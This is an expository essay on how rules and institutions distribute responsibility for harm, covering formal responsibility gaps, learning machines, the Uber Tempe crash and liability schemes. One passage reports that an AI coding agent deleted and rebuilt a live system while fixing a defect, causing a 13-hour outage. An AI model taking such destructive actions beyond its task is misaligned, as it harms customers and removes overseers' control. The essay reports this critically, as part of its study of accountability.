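If better institutions are the remedy, as Elizabeth Kahn thinks, it matters how their rules distribute responsibility. Some philosophers and computer scientists study this by modelling a decision procedure as a game. They specify who chooses, in what order, what each person knows and which combinations of choices cause harm, then work out who is responsible for each harmful result. Under some definitions of responsibility, the rules can leave nobody responsible for a harm even though everyone involved was competent and knew what was at stake.

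### Responsibility as the power to prevent harm

Much of this work starts from the principle that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have acted differently. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt examined this principle in 1969 and gave examples that count against it. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, turn the principle into a definition. An agent, which may be a person, an organisation or a machine, is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if at some point it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. A strategy is a plan for every choice the agent might face.

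*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) applies the definition to two factories on a river where the fish die only if both factories pollute. If both do, each could have guaranteed the fish's survival by not polluting, so both are responsible. In this formal sense, diffusion of responsibility means that two or more agents are responsible for the same outcome, regardless of how responsible anyone feels.

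A plea for clemency can produce a formal responsibility gap, which is a harm for which no agent is responsible. In many US states, a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor support his petition. The board decides first. Suppose it turns down an innocent prisoner. The board had no sure way to save him, because the governor might have refused even if the board had supported the petition. The governor could not overrule the board. Neither is therefore counterfactually responsible. If the board supports the petition and the governor refuses it, the governor alone is responsible.

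Clearing the board of responsibility is odd, because the board ended the prisoner's last hope. Thompson rejected the excuse that someone else would have done the same, but the counterfactual test excuses people on the weaker ground that someone else might have. In the mouse experiment by Falk and colleagues, no member of a group of eight could guarantee that the mice lived, so under this test nobody was responsible for their deaths, not even the people who took the €10.

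The test can also single out someone who did nothing wrong. Jiang and Naumov describe a driver who braked at a yellow light and was hit by a lorry too heavy to stop in time. He could have prevented the collision by driving on, and the lorry driver could not have prevented it, so under the test only the first driver is responsible, even though he was trying to obey the law. Frankfurt's principle gave a necessary condition for moral responsibility, but the formal definition treats it as sufficient. It is safer to read the results as showing only who could have prevented the harm by acting alone.

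### Three teams choosing in turn

Suppose three teams at a company each have a model update ready. They choose in turn whether to ship or hold it, and each team sees the earlier choices. Everyone knows that any one update alone is harmless but two or more together will harm users. Four of the eight possible sequences of choices are harmful.

The first team is never counterfactually responsible. Even if it holds, the other two might both ship.

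Now suppose the first and second teams both ship. Harm is then certain, and the third team can't prevent it. The second team could have held, but the third might still have shipped, so the second had no sure way to prevent harm. There is therefore a responsibility gap whatever the third team does.

If the sequence is ship-hold-ship, the third team saw that one update had gone out and could have prevented harm by holding. The first two teams had no such power, so only the third is responsible.

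In hold-ship-ship, the second and third teams could each have prevented harm by holding. If the second had held, only one team would have been left able to ship. Both are responsible, so this sequence produces diffusion.

Whether a team's act is pivotal depends on what the other teams actually did, while counterfactual responsibility depends on everything they might have done. In ship-ship-hold, the first team was pivotal because, if it had held and the others had chosen as they did, only one update would have gone out.

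The same reasoning works for any number of teams, n, where harm follows if at least m of them ship. A team can guarantee safety only if at least n − m earlier teams have held, since its own hold then leaves too few teams to reach m. Somebody is therefore responsible only when exactly m teams ship and the last team is one of them. With twelve teams and harm at six, 2,510 sequences are harmful, and 2,048 of them (82%) leave nobody responsible. This percentage is a share of the harmful sequences and doesn't estimate how often each would happen. The result is perverse as an account of blame, because teams can escape responsibility by being more reckless. But it correctly describes their power, since once too many teams have shipped, no single one of them could have been sure of stopping the harm.

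Letting teams see earlier choices helps, because if all three chose at the same moment, none could guarantee safety and none would be responsible for any harm. The order of choices can also matter. Jiang and Naumov imagine a dance team of one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles, which is disqualified unless Ann's costume is the same colour as at least one of the men's. If all three choose independently, nobody can guarantee a match. If Ann chooses first, either man can match her, so both are responsible for a failure. If she chooses last, only she is responsible. But no order removes the responsibility gap in the clemency case, because whoever decides first can refuse without having had the power to save the prisoner.

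### Elected dictatorships

Naumov and Tao asked which procedures never produce diffusion. They count good outcomes as well as bad ones, so two people who could each have blocked a good law share responsibility for passing it. They define a dictator as an agent who can bring about any possible outcome, whatever the others do. In an elected dictatorship, every sequence of choices reaches a point at which some agent is a dictator for the rest of the procedure. The earlier choices determine who that agent is, so no actual election is needed.

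The main theorem is that when agents act in turn and know all the earlier choices, any procedure without diffusion is an elected dictatorship. If there are only two agents, one of them is a dictator from the start.

The proof depends on a case in which one agent could exclude an outcome early on and a different agent could exclude it later. If neither does and the outcome occurs, both are responsible. To avoid this, the procedure must keep every outcome open until the last agent chooses, and that agent can then pick any of them.

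Naumov and Tao give a hypothetical example with a colonial assembly, a governor and a king. After passing a bill, the assembly sends it either to the king, whose decision is final, or to the governor. The governor can return it to the assembly for a final vote or refer it to the king. No one is a dictator at the start, but either the assembly or the king always ends up free to decide the outcome, and only that agent is responsible for it.

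The three-team procedure is not an elected dictatorship, because after ship-ship no team has ever been able to choose between harm and safety. The theorem therefore implies that the procedure must produce diffusion somewhere, as it does in hold-ship-ship. The company could change this by putting one manager in charge of the second and third updates. She could always prevent harm by holding both, and the first team could never prevent it by itself, so she alone would be responsible for every harm. She could also cause harm by shipping both, which would make her a dictator, as the theorem requires when there are two agents.

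An elected dictatorship can still diffuse responsibility. In Naumov and Tao's model of the US Constitution, Congress is a dictator from the start because it can pass a bill over the President's veto. Naumov and Tao deny in their introduction that this procedure is an elected dictatorship, but it meets their formal definition. Yet if the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override him, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because either could have made it law.

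The theorem is less restrictive in practice than it sounds, because it depends on counting shared responsibility for good outcomes as diffusion. The clemency procedure is not an elected dictatorship, yet it never makes two agents responsible for an execution. It diffuses responsibility only when the prisoner is spared, since both the board and the governor could have prevented that. A company that wants to know whom to blame for bad outcomes may accept shared responsibility for good ones.

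### How hard it is to check a procedure

With three teams, a manager can list all eight sequences and check them by hand. Forty yes-or-no choices give more than a trillion sequences, so a larger procedure needs a shorter description than a full list, such as a logical formula that picks out the harmful combinations. Jiang and Naumov studied how hard it is to use such a formula to find gaps and diffusion when each agent acts once in a fixed order.

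The difficulty comes from nested conditions. To confirm that there is no gap, a checker must show that for every harmful combination of choices, there was some action an agent could have taken that would have avoided harm for every set of later choices. Problems of this form ("for every, there is some, for every") belong to a class called Π₃, and the gap problem is Π₃-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class.

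Ruling out diffusion is a little simpler. For every harmful combination and every pair of agents, the checker must show that at least one of the two had no sure way to prevent harm. An agent has no sure way if, for every action open to it, some set of later choices leads to harm. This condition has the form "for every, there is some", which makes the problem Π₂-complete. The researchers were surprised to find that checking that a procedure has neither gaps nor diffusion is also Π₂-complete, which puts it in a lower class than checking for gaps alone.

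Nobody knows a method for problems of either kind that is efficient in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. However, according to Jiang and Naumov, an earlier study by Shi found that a computer can check for gaps in a reasonable time if someone has already written out the whole tree of choices. Some rules are also simple enough to check just by counting, such as the rule that harm follows when at least m of n teams ship.

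The results matter more when harm depends on particular combinations of many settings, as it did at the bank. Even then, the more basic obstacle is that the checker needs a formula that identifies the harmful combinations. To write one, the bank's staff would already have needed to know that combining the standard value with the new pass mark was harmful.

### Contributing to a sufficient set of causes

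The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees use a weaker test, under which gaps are much rarer. In a 2009 draft, *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, they called it "too quick" to conclude that joint action leaves a shortfall in individual responsibility. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, they hold that a person is responsible for an outcome if she meets three conditions. She must be able to act intentionally and tell right from wrong. Her act must have been a cause of the outcome. And she must have had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it, even if that alternative would not have guaranteed a better result.

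For the second condition they use the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. An act is a cause if it belongs to a set of things that actually happened and were together enough for the outcome, and the set would not have been enough without it. The test is closely related to the one Thompson borrowed from Hart and Honoré.

In the three-team example, any two shipped updates are enough to cause harm, but one alone is not. So when harm results, every team that shipped is a cause. Each could also have avoided contributing by holding its update, so if holding was reasonable, each is responsible. The table compares this verdict with those of the counterfactual test and a third test, based on who removed the last chance of a harmless outcome.

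| Choices | Had a sure way to prevent harm | Removed the last chance of avoiding harm | Contributed to a sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship, ship, ship | Nobody | Second team | All three teams |
| Ship, ship, hold | Nobody | Second team | First and second |
| Ship, hold, ship | Third team | Third team | First and third |
| Hold, ship, ship | Second and third | Third team | Second and third |

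The NESS test removes both gaps but makes at least two teams responsible for every harm. Under this test, the third team in ship-ship-ship is also responsible, although harm was already certain when that team chose. This seems reasonable if the third team shipped without caring what would happen, but harsh if it shipped a useful update because nothing it did could make matters worse. Parfit's treatment of the two snipers raises the same difficulty.

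The third test is what logicians call responsibility for "seeing to" an outcome. Mohsen and Naumov (2026) point out in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* that when agents act in turn, at most one of them can be responsible in this sense. The test gives a clear answer in every row of the table, but the first team is never responsible under it, even in the ship-ship-ship row.

Mohsen and Naumov also describe a "second-order" responsibility, proposed by Shi, for cases where no one is counterfactually responsible. An agent has it if the agent could have guaranteed that someone would be responsible for any harm. In ship-ship, both teams that shipped have this responsibility. If the first had held, harm could have come only through hold-ship-ship, for which two teams are responsible. If the second had held, harm could have come only through the third team's choice. This fits the intuition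 that the first two teams bear some responsibility, without implying that either could have prevented the harm alone.

### Voids in committees

Braham and van Hees call an outcome for which no individual is responsible a responsibility void. Their weaker test still allows some. Two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and there are two equally likely places. Each goes to a different one. Neither could have chosen a place with a better chance of success, so neither is responsible for the missed meeting. (Both may be responsible for forgetting to settle the place, but that was an earlier decision.)

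They prove that a procedure without a dictator can rule out voids only if it allows what they call fragmentation, in which people are responsible for different features of one outcome. Suppose a hiring committee has to choose among two social choice theorists, Ben and Alice, and an econometrician, Charlie. The votes are tied, and the chairman breaks the tie by voting for Ben. A member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist, because she could have voted for Charlie, but she is not responsible for the hiring of a man. A member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the hiring of a man but not of a social choice theorist. Only the chairman is responsible for every feature of the outcome.

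This is less alarming than a responsibility gap, but someone who asks an organisation to justify a decision may get several partial answers and find that no one can defend the decision as a whole.

*The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) studies committees that vote on separate criteria. In its main example, three members vote on whether a job candidate is good at research, good at teaching and reliable at administration. The committee will interview her if each criterion gets a majority. The first member thinks only her research is weak, the second only her teaching and the third only her administration. Each criterion passes by two votes to one, so the committee invites a candidate whom every member would have rejected. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in a similar case that no member is responsible.

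Braham and van Hees disagree, because each member could have made an invitation less likely by voting "no" on all three criteria, though this would have meant voting against her own opinion on two of them. Duijf and Van De Putte accept the argument if such votes are permissible. Their permissibility is a large assumption for safety reviews, where a company wants its reviewers to report what they believe. If a tester could block a bad release only by misreporting a good result, it is hard to blame her for reporting honestly.

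Duijf and Van De Putte show that other procedures of this kind can leave voids even if members may vote untruthfully. They also prove that no voids arise when the rule for combining the criteria is monotonic, which means roughly that meeting a criterion can only push the decision in one direction. A member who wants to prevent a decision then knows which way to vote. If a criterion counts for the decision in some combinations and against it in others, she may be as unable to choose well as the friends who forgot to arrange a meeting place. Software settings can behave like this, since two changes may be safe together but harmful if a company makes only one of them.

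### Probability, ignorance and degrees of blame

The counterfactual test does not account for how likely the other agents were to do harm. Suppose harm occurs if at least two of three teams ship, and each later team ships 30% of the time regardless of earlier decisions. By shipping, the first team raises the chance of harm from 9% to 51%. If the second team then ships as well, it raises the chance from 30% to 100%. Yet if the third team also ships, neither of the first two is responsible under the counterfactual test. If the first team holds and the other two ship, the test treats those two alike, although the second raised the chance of harm only from zero to 30% and the third raised it to 100%.

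*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accounts for chance and assigns degrees of responsibility using the Shapley value, the averaging method that can also divide an effect among several changes. In one example, an agent with a 0.8 chance of being able to stop the outcome has a higher degree of responsibility than an agent with a 0.4 chance. Applied to the sufficient-set test in the three-team example, the method would give each team a third of the responsibility if all three ship. If one team holds and the other two ship, those two would each get half. These are reasonable measures of causal contribution, but using them to measure blame repeats the mistake of equal shares that Parfit warned about, because a team would become less blameworthy each time another joined in.

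Ignorance is a bigger omission. The three teams knew that two updates would cause harm, whereas nobody at the bank knew what the standard value and the new pass mark would do together. Suppose the loan officer's only power was to overrule a refusal. Then the analyst, the risk manager and the officer each had a sure way to get the nurse her loan. The formal verdict is diffusion among three people, not a gap. But all three had excuses, and if those excuses are good, no one meets the usual conditions for blame. A formal gap is a lack of power to prevent harm, while a gap in the ordinary philosophical sense can also result from a lack of knowledge. (A separate literature uses the same term for harms done by machines that are not moral agents.)

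Braham and van Hees say that they assume people have the relevant knowledge, and that they set aside formal roles and people's influence on one another. These simplifications are reasonable for studying the effect of rules alone. But real cases may not fit them, so a procedure without formal gaps can still leave many people harmed and no one to blame.

### Whether several responsible people are a fault

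Naumov and Tao treat diffusion as generally undesirable because it can lead to bystander behaviour and to a "circle of blame", in which each party points to another. Mohsen and Naumov take nearly the opposite view of the same formal property. They want at least k agents to be responsible for every harmful outcome ("peer k-oversight") because AI agents can make mistakes or go rogue. If two agents can each prevent every harm, one can fail without causing disaster.

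In Mohsen and Naumov's main example, six factories discharge waste in turn, each into one of two lakes, and the fish in a lake die if four factories use it. An AI agent that controlled all six would be responsible for any harm, but nothing would protect the lakes from its errors. If one agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three, each can keep all the fish alive whatever the other does. Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of the choices achieves k-oversight, a division among just k agents does too. A computer can find such a division efficiently if someone has written out all the possible choices.

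Their method divides the choices about the three updates between two reviewers. The first reviewer makes the first choice. If she ships, the second reviewer makes both remaining choices. If she holds, she also makes the second choice, and the second reviewer makes only the third. The first reviewer can always prevent harm by holding twice, and the second by holding whenever he has a choice. Both are therefore responsible for every harm. This removes the gap, although the updates, their order and the safety limit are unchanged. No way of dividing these choices among reviewers could make three people responsible every time.

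Whether this makes users safer depends on how the reviewers behave. Each reviewer, like the bystanders to the seizure, may do less because someone else could also act.

A second reviewer can be worth having even if both reviewers become less careful. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 60% of harmful updates. Two reviewers who miss faults independently will together catch at least as many if each catches at least about 37%. If they tend to miss the same faults, perhaps because they rely on the same test, each must catch more than that. Giving both reviewers a veto also blocks more good updates. If each wrongly blocks 10% of good updates, independently of the other, together they block 19%.

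## Who should answer for the harm?

Two reviewers with vetoes stop more harmful updates than one, but some will still get through. Someone then has to explain the harm, pay for it or take the blame. Some philosophers think learning machines can leave nobody who fits any of these roles. Others think the right people usually exist but nobody has made them answer.

### Machines that learn after they leave the factory

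The debate began in 2004, when Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that some machines act in ways that neither their makers nor their users control. He starts with ordinary machines. The manufacturer passes control of a machine to the operator by describing in a manual what it will do. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes neither the manufacturer nor the operator has control. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars with a 20-minute signal delay, and it falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss.

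Matthias then imagines a Mars vehicle that learns to choose its route from stored images of the ground it has crossed and records of how difficult each crossing was. If it drives into a hole, no command from the operator caused the loss. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on data it collected after landing. Matthias thinks neither had enough control to be responsible, and he calls this a responsibility gap. He thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that its traditional ways of assigning responsibility will fail.

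The type of learning matters to his argument. People can read and correct the rules in an older expert system. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of many connections, so people have to infer its knowledge from its behaviour. A machine that learns by trial and error while in use also has to make mistakes to improve. A lift controller adapting to new traffic in an office tower might leave an executive waiting for half an hour, even though nobody built or operated it badly.

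Some of Matthias's examples support a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. In one, the programmer of a system that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsies chose to make missed cancers very unlikely and accept more false alarms in return. He can't predict which healthy patients will get a frightening diagnosis, but he knows that some will. He therefore controls the risk without controlling each result. Matthias concedes something similar about the lift when he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without adequate warnings.

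The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later argued that this was one of four gaps. They call this one the culpability gap, in which no human can fairly take the blame. In a moral accountability gap, the people who build or use a system can't explain its behaviour to those it affects, as when the loan officer can't tell the nurse why she scored 611. In a public accountability gap, the same failure occurs in a public body, as when a benefits office can't explain its automated decisions to citizens. In an active responsibility gap, people don't know about their duty to prevent harm, or lack the means or motivation to carry it out. The bank had a gap of this kind because it didn't assign anyone to check its settings in combination.

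Closing one gap can leave the others open. Better records would let the officer explain the score without making anyone guilty. If the analyst were punished, the nurse would still learn nothing about her application.

### The case against responsibility gaps

Sceptics reply that people can be responsible with less control than the argument requires. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a commander can be responsible for an autonomous weapon's unlawful killings even though she doesn't control what the weapon does. She doesn't control every movement of a soldier either, but she decides whether to send him and on what orders, and that can be enough to make her responsible. By the same reasoning, a hospital that switches on the cancer program controls whether patients face its errors.

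Daniel Tigard objects to the argument's idea of responsibility. Llorca Albareda (2024), in *Uncovering the Gap*, counts him among those who think responsibility is richer and more dynamic than the argument assumes. Even when blame would be unfair, people can still demand an explanation, an apology or a change in practice. Peter Königs asks those who claim there is a responsibility gap to say exactly when it occurs and why it would be bad. People often take risks without knowing precisely what will follow, and nobody sees a new moral problem in every resulting accident. If victims receive compensation and makers have good reason to be careful, it isn't obvious that anything more needs to be done when nobody is to blame.

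*Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, published on the Blog of the APA, gives a practical version of the sceptical case. A company that deploys an AI system usually decides its goals, its safeguards, who monitors it and when a person steps in. The company also knows a good deal about how such systems fail, for example that chatbots invent facts and that models do worse on unfamiliar data. It can test for such problems even if it can't predict the particular failure. When a harm was unforeseeable, the company should get less blame but still has to repair the damage, compensate people and prevent the harm from happening again.

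The article, by a consultant on responsible AI, overstates its legal evidence. She writes that courts found the businesses in her examples responsible in some way, but by her own account one of them settled and another only lost an argument about free speech. Her philosophical point, which doesn't depend on those cases, implies that an apparent gap in responsibility is often a lack of evidence, because nobody kept the records, or a lack of will, because nobody made the company answer for the harm.

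This argument works well against the example of the learning Mars vehicle, which somebody chose to build and send, but it helps less with the nurse. "The company that deploys the system" consists of many analysts, managers and officers, so the problem of many hands remains even if the sceptics have removed the special problem about machines. Llorca Albareda argues, in outline, that the debate must end with one of two conclusions. Either the gap is a case of many hands, or we must accept that collectives can be responsible. He adds that AI creates some new things to answer for, such as the databases and the criteria that developers use in training.

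### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo testing Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel and was supposed to be ready to take over. The National Transportation Safety Board, a US agency, investigates such accidents without assigning fault or blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the final seconds before the crash from the car's data.

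| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
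| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also not designed it to consider that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross, so the correct classification would not have closed that gap. Yet the company trained its operators to expect such pedestrians, and the operators encountered them routinely.

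The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber's design switched both off whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Uber also made its own software wait one second before braking hard to avoid a collision, in case of a false alarm, and the software did not alert the operator during that second. If the strongest braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent the crash, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact. The one-second delay started 1.2 seconds before impact, so the alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

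Volvo later simulated its own braking system with 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo was testing its own product. But Thatcham Research, a British research centre, repeated the conditions on a closed track with a dummy, and the same model of car either stopped in time or slowed substantially.

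Vasquez looked down towards the centre console about six seconds before impact and looked up again with about one second left. During the trip, she looked there for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. A television show was streaming on her account throughout. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet, but its data show that she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said that she was looking at work messages on a company phone, and that the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat. The camera didn't show what she was looking at, so the video can't establish which account is true, but in all of them she wasn't watching the road.

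Uber put two people in each car until autumn 2017, when it moved to one. A new tablet had made it easier to record unusual events, and using one operator per car let the company run more cars. Uber's cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. They still caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked a recording of Vasquez before the crash.

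Uber had a reason for each change. But the people who switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, delayed braking by Uber's own software and removed the second operator all relied on the remaining operator's attention as the safeguard.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR reports that prosecutors had earlier declined to charge Uber as a corporation.

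### Was the operator a moral crumple zone?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest to an automated system who takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation and the company behind it. The term implies both that this person had little control and that she took more than her share of the blame.

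Vasquez fits the second claim better than the first. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash. The agency also cites consistent findings that people are very bad at watching for failures in an automated system, and get worse as the system becomes more reliable. Vasquez had completed that route 73 times in autonomous mode. This would largely excuse a driver whose mind wandered, but it is less of an excuse for one who had a television show playing.

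At the sentencing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to watch the road. In fact, after the second operator was removed, she also had to record unusual events on the tablet. But she wasn't doing that before the crash, so the extra work doesn't explain why she was looking down.

Vasquez and several people at Uber were all causally responsible for the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. But the crash would probably not have happened if the Volvo's own automatic braking had been switched on. In Uber's simulation, a version of the software from six months later began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) note in *Unravelling responsibility for AI* that being causally responsible doesn't require being the most important cause. Any ranking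 of responsibility has to depend on fault. Vasquez's fault was serious, and so was Uber's, because the company had already caught 18 operators with phones and then relied on an operator working alone.

Vasquez was partly to blame but received almost all of the punishment. Elish's term is more useful if it covers people like her, because few operators in real accidents are blameless.

*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) applies the idea of a crumple zone to AI agents. It reports that in December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a defect in a service that tracks customers' costs. Kiro deleted the live system and rebuilt it, which caused a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon attributed this to "user error" because an engineer had broader permissions than appropriate. The engineer had no chance to interrupt the agent and looks more like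 a pure crumple zone than Vasquez does. But the account is second-hand and doesn't establish who set the permissions. If the engineer did, he would bear some of the blame. Amazon also had a rule that two people must approve such changes, but it had not extended the rule to AI agents, and the company is responsible for that omission.

Adding a human check can create more crumple zones. In *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) imagine a therapist who supervises several chatbots at once and takes over when one gives a response on a list of warning signs. She is responsible for failures she has little power to prevent. Medsker and Virmani think real oversight requires information about what the system proposes and why, enough time to evaluate it, and a power to refuse that is built into the system. Vasquez could take the wheel at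 any time, but the software didn't warn her of the danger until 0.2 seconds before impact. The loan officer could refuse to follow a score but lacked the information and time to evaluate it.

### Giving each person a share

We could divide responsibility among everyone involved according to what they contributed, knew and could have changed, instead of blaming the nearest person. In Tempe, the managers who removed the second operator would share responsibility, because they could have reversed that decision and had reason to know that operators used their phones. Percy and d'Avila Garcez propose something similar for firms. The developer of a model, the company that builds a product on it and the user would each answer for their own contribution, and each supplier would pass test results and contractual guarantees to the next firm.

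The problem is that a company can easily avoid knowledge by dividing its work so that nobody sees enough to be at fault. Each person's share of the responsibility then shrinks to almost nothing. Contracts between firms have a similar weakness, because every component can meet its guarantee while the combination fails.

Defenders can reply that one person's responsibility doesn't shrink because others share it. A manager who decides what her staff will find out can be fully responsible for that decision, whatever anyone else did. This reply succeeds against Uber, which had installed the cameras but seldom looked at the recordings. It doesn't help in cases where nobody had any reason to look.

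### Treating the organisation as an agent

The philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation can itself be morally responsible. Every corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart and rules for when a decision counts as the company's. When managers follow those rules and act on company policy, the company does something intentionally, even if none of them personally wanted it.

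Christian List and Philip Pettit set three conditions for holding a group responsible. The group must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand the options and obtain evidence about them, and have the control to choose between them. They also warn that if we hold only individuals responsible, people may have an incentive to organise so that a group does harm for which no member is to blame.

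Uber seems to meet these conditions. The NTSB attributed much of what went wrong to an "inadequate safety culture", which describes the company rather than any one employee. After the crash, Uber's self-driving division created an independent safety department, put a second person back in each car, and kept the Volvo's emergency braking on. Since Uber could revise its plans in response to evidence, it could have done so earlier.

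An individualist can describe all of this as decisions by managers. Porter and colleagues take a middle position, accepting institutions as moral agents but holding that their agency ultimately reduces to that of their members. This makes it less clear how a company could be to blame when every member has a good excuse, which is the case the theory is meant to deal with.

Another objection is that a company can't feel guilt or go to prison, and a fine costs shareholders and perhaps employees who did nothing wrong. But those people also benefit when the company does well, so it isn't clearly unfair that they lose something when things go badly. Blaming the company also doesn't have to excuse anyone inside it. List and Pettit intend corporate responsibility to add to the responsibility of individuals. Their theory helps less when two separate firms cause the harm, because the bank and its vendor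 have no shared procedure for making decisions.

Porter and colleagues say an AI system can't be a responsible agent because it can't choose to act otherwise. Percy and d'Avila Garcez suggest that sufficiently autonomous agents will have to be accountable much as users are. There may be a practical case for identifying each agent and being able to restrict it, but a person or company would still have to provide any money the agent used to compensate a victim.

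### Deciding in advance who will answer

A different approach is to assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. Helen Nissenbaum recommended strict liability for producers of defective consumer software, partly because they are best placed to prevent the harm. Ibo van de Poel and his colleagues emphasise forward-looking responsibility for preventing harm.

Strict liability has an advantage when nobody knows how much checking is reasonable. Suppose the bank's settings cause 200 unjustified refusals a year, each costing the applicant $1,500 because she has to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, for a total of $300,000. Testing the settings together would cost $50,000 a year and reduce the loss to $100,000. If the bank pays only when it is at fault, and no court or industry body expects such tests, it pays nothing and has no financial reason to run them. If it must pay regardless of fault,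 spending $50,000 on the tests saves it $200,000 in compensation.

This depends on victims making claims. If only one in ten discovers what happened, the bank would pay $30,000 without the tests and $10,000 with them, so testing would save it $20,000, less than the tests cost. An applicant who gets a letter with the word "decline" is unlikely to find out what happened. Strict liability therefore has to come with some duty to look for the harm and tell the people affected.

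Strict liability decides only whether the company or the nurse bears the loss, and the company can spread it over all its customers. Some people object that this is unfair to a careful company, but holding the company liable doesn't imply that it did anything wrong. They also object that the cost will discourage useful products, which is a more serious worry when most of a product's benefits go to people who don't pay for it, as with a cheap diagnostic program in a poor region that has no pathologist.

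A rule that fixes who is responsible also means that victims don't have to investigate who caused the harm. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard the case of Jake Moffatt, who had followed wrong advice about bereavement fares from Air Canada's chatbot. Medsker and Virmani report that the airline called the chatbot a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected that argument and awarded Moffatt C$812. The decision rested on negligence, not strict liability, but Moffatt did not have to identify the employee or supplier behind the mistake. Medsker and Virmani note that his case was unusually simple, with one victim and one obvious cause.

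Giving someone a role can also go wrong by making them a crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for harm they had little power to prevent. At Uber's self-driving division, the head of operations was also the safety manager, although he had no experience in safety management. Appointing someone helps only if they also get information and the power to act. The AI coder in charge of safety had that power.

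### Sharing a duty to change the system

Iris Marion Young thought blame was often the wrong response to harms that many people cause by acting normally. Someone who buys a cheap shirt does nothing unusual, but millions of such purchases help sustain factories with terrible conditions. On her social connection model, everyone who contributes to an unjust structure shares a forward-looking responsibility to work with others to change it. How much each person should do depends on their power, how much they benefit from the structure, their interest in changing it, and whether they belong to a group that could act together. Even victims share the responsibility, because they have the strongest interest in change and know most about the problem.

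The NTSB took a similar approach to the Tempe crash, although it didn't use her theory. It made six recommendations to four bodies: a federal regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of state vehicle authorities, and Uber. Each was about what that body could do to prevent another death. The recommendations addressed the fact that Arizona let companies test self-driving cars on its roads without applying for approval, which Vasquez's prosecution could not do. But the recommendations weren't binding. The agency complained that Arizona still had no application process more than a year after the crash.

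Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's last book, pressed a related objection. If people never deserve blame for ignoring this responsibility, they can go on ignoring it without consequence. It seems better to say that someone who had a duty to act and did nothing is at fault. Young was willing to criticise such people but reluctant to blame them, because she thought blame makes people defensive and divides those who need to cooperate. She may be right about how people react, which is a reason to be careful about expressing blame, but it doesn't show that nobody deserves it.

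### Who answers for the nurse's loan?

The analyst who chose the standard value could not have foreseen the higher pass mark. The table applies the four approaches to his decision and to a variation in which the vendor caused the refusal by retraining its model without telling the bank.

| Approach | The analyst | What the nurse can expect | If the vendor's retraining caused the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
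| Individual shares | Little or no blame, if he recorded the value and his reason | Blame for any manager who should have known that settings interact | Blame for vendor staff who knew that lenders relied on stable scores |
| Organisation as agent | No blame | An admission of wrongdoing, if the bank could reasonably have tested the settings together | Separate judgements on the bank and the vendor |
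| Answering in advance | No blame, unless checking combinations was his task | Compensation from the bank, whether or not it was at fault | Compensation from whichever firm the rule names |
| Shared duty to reform | A duty to help change the practice | Reform of how lenders treat career breaks, but no compensation as such | The same duty, extended to the vendor and its other customers |

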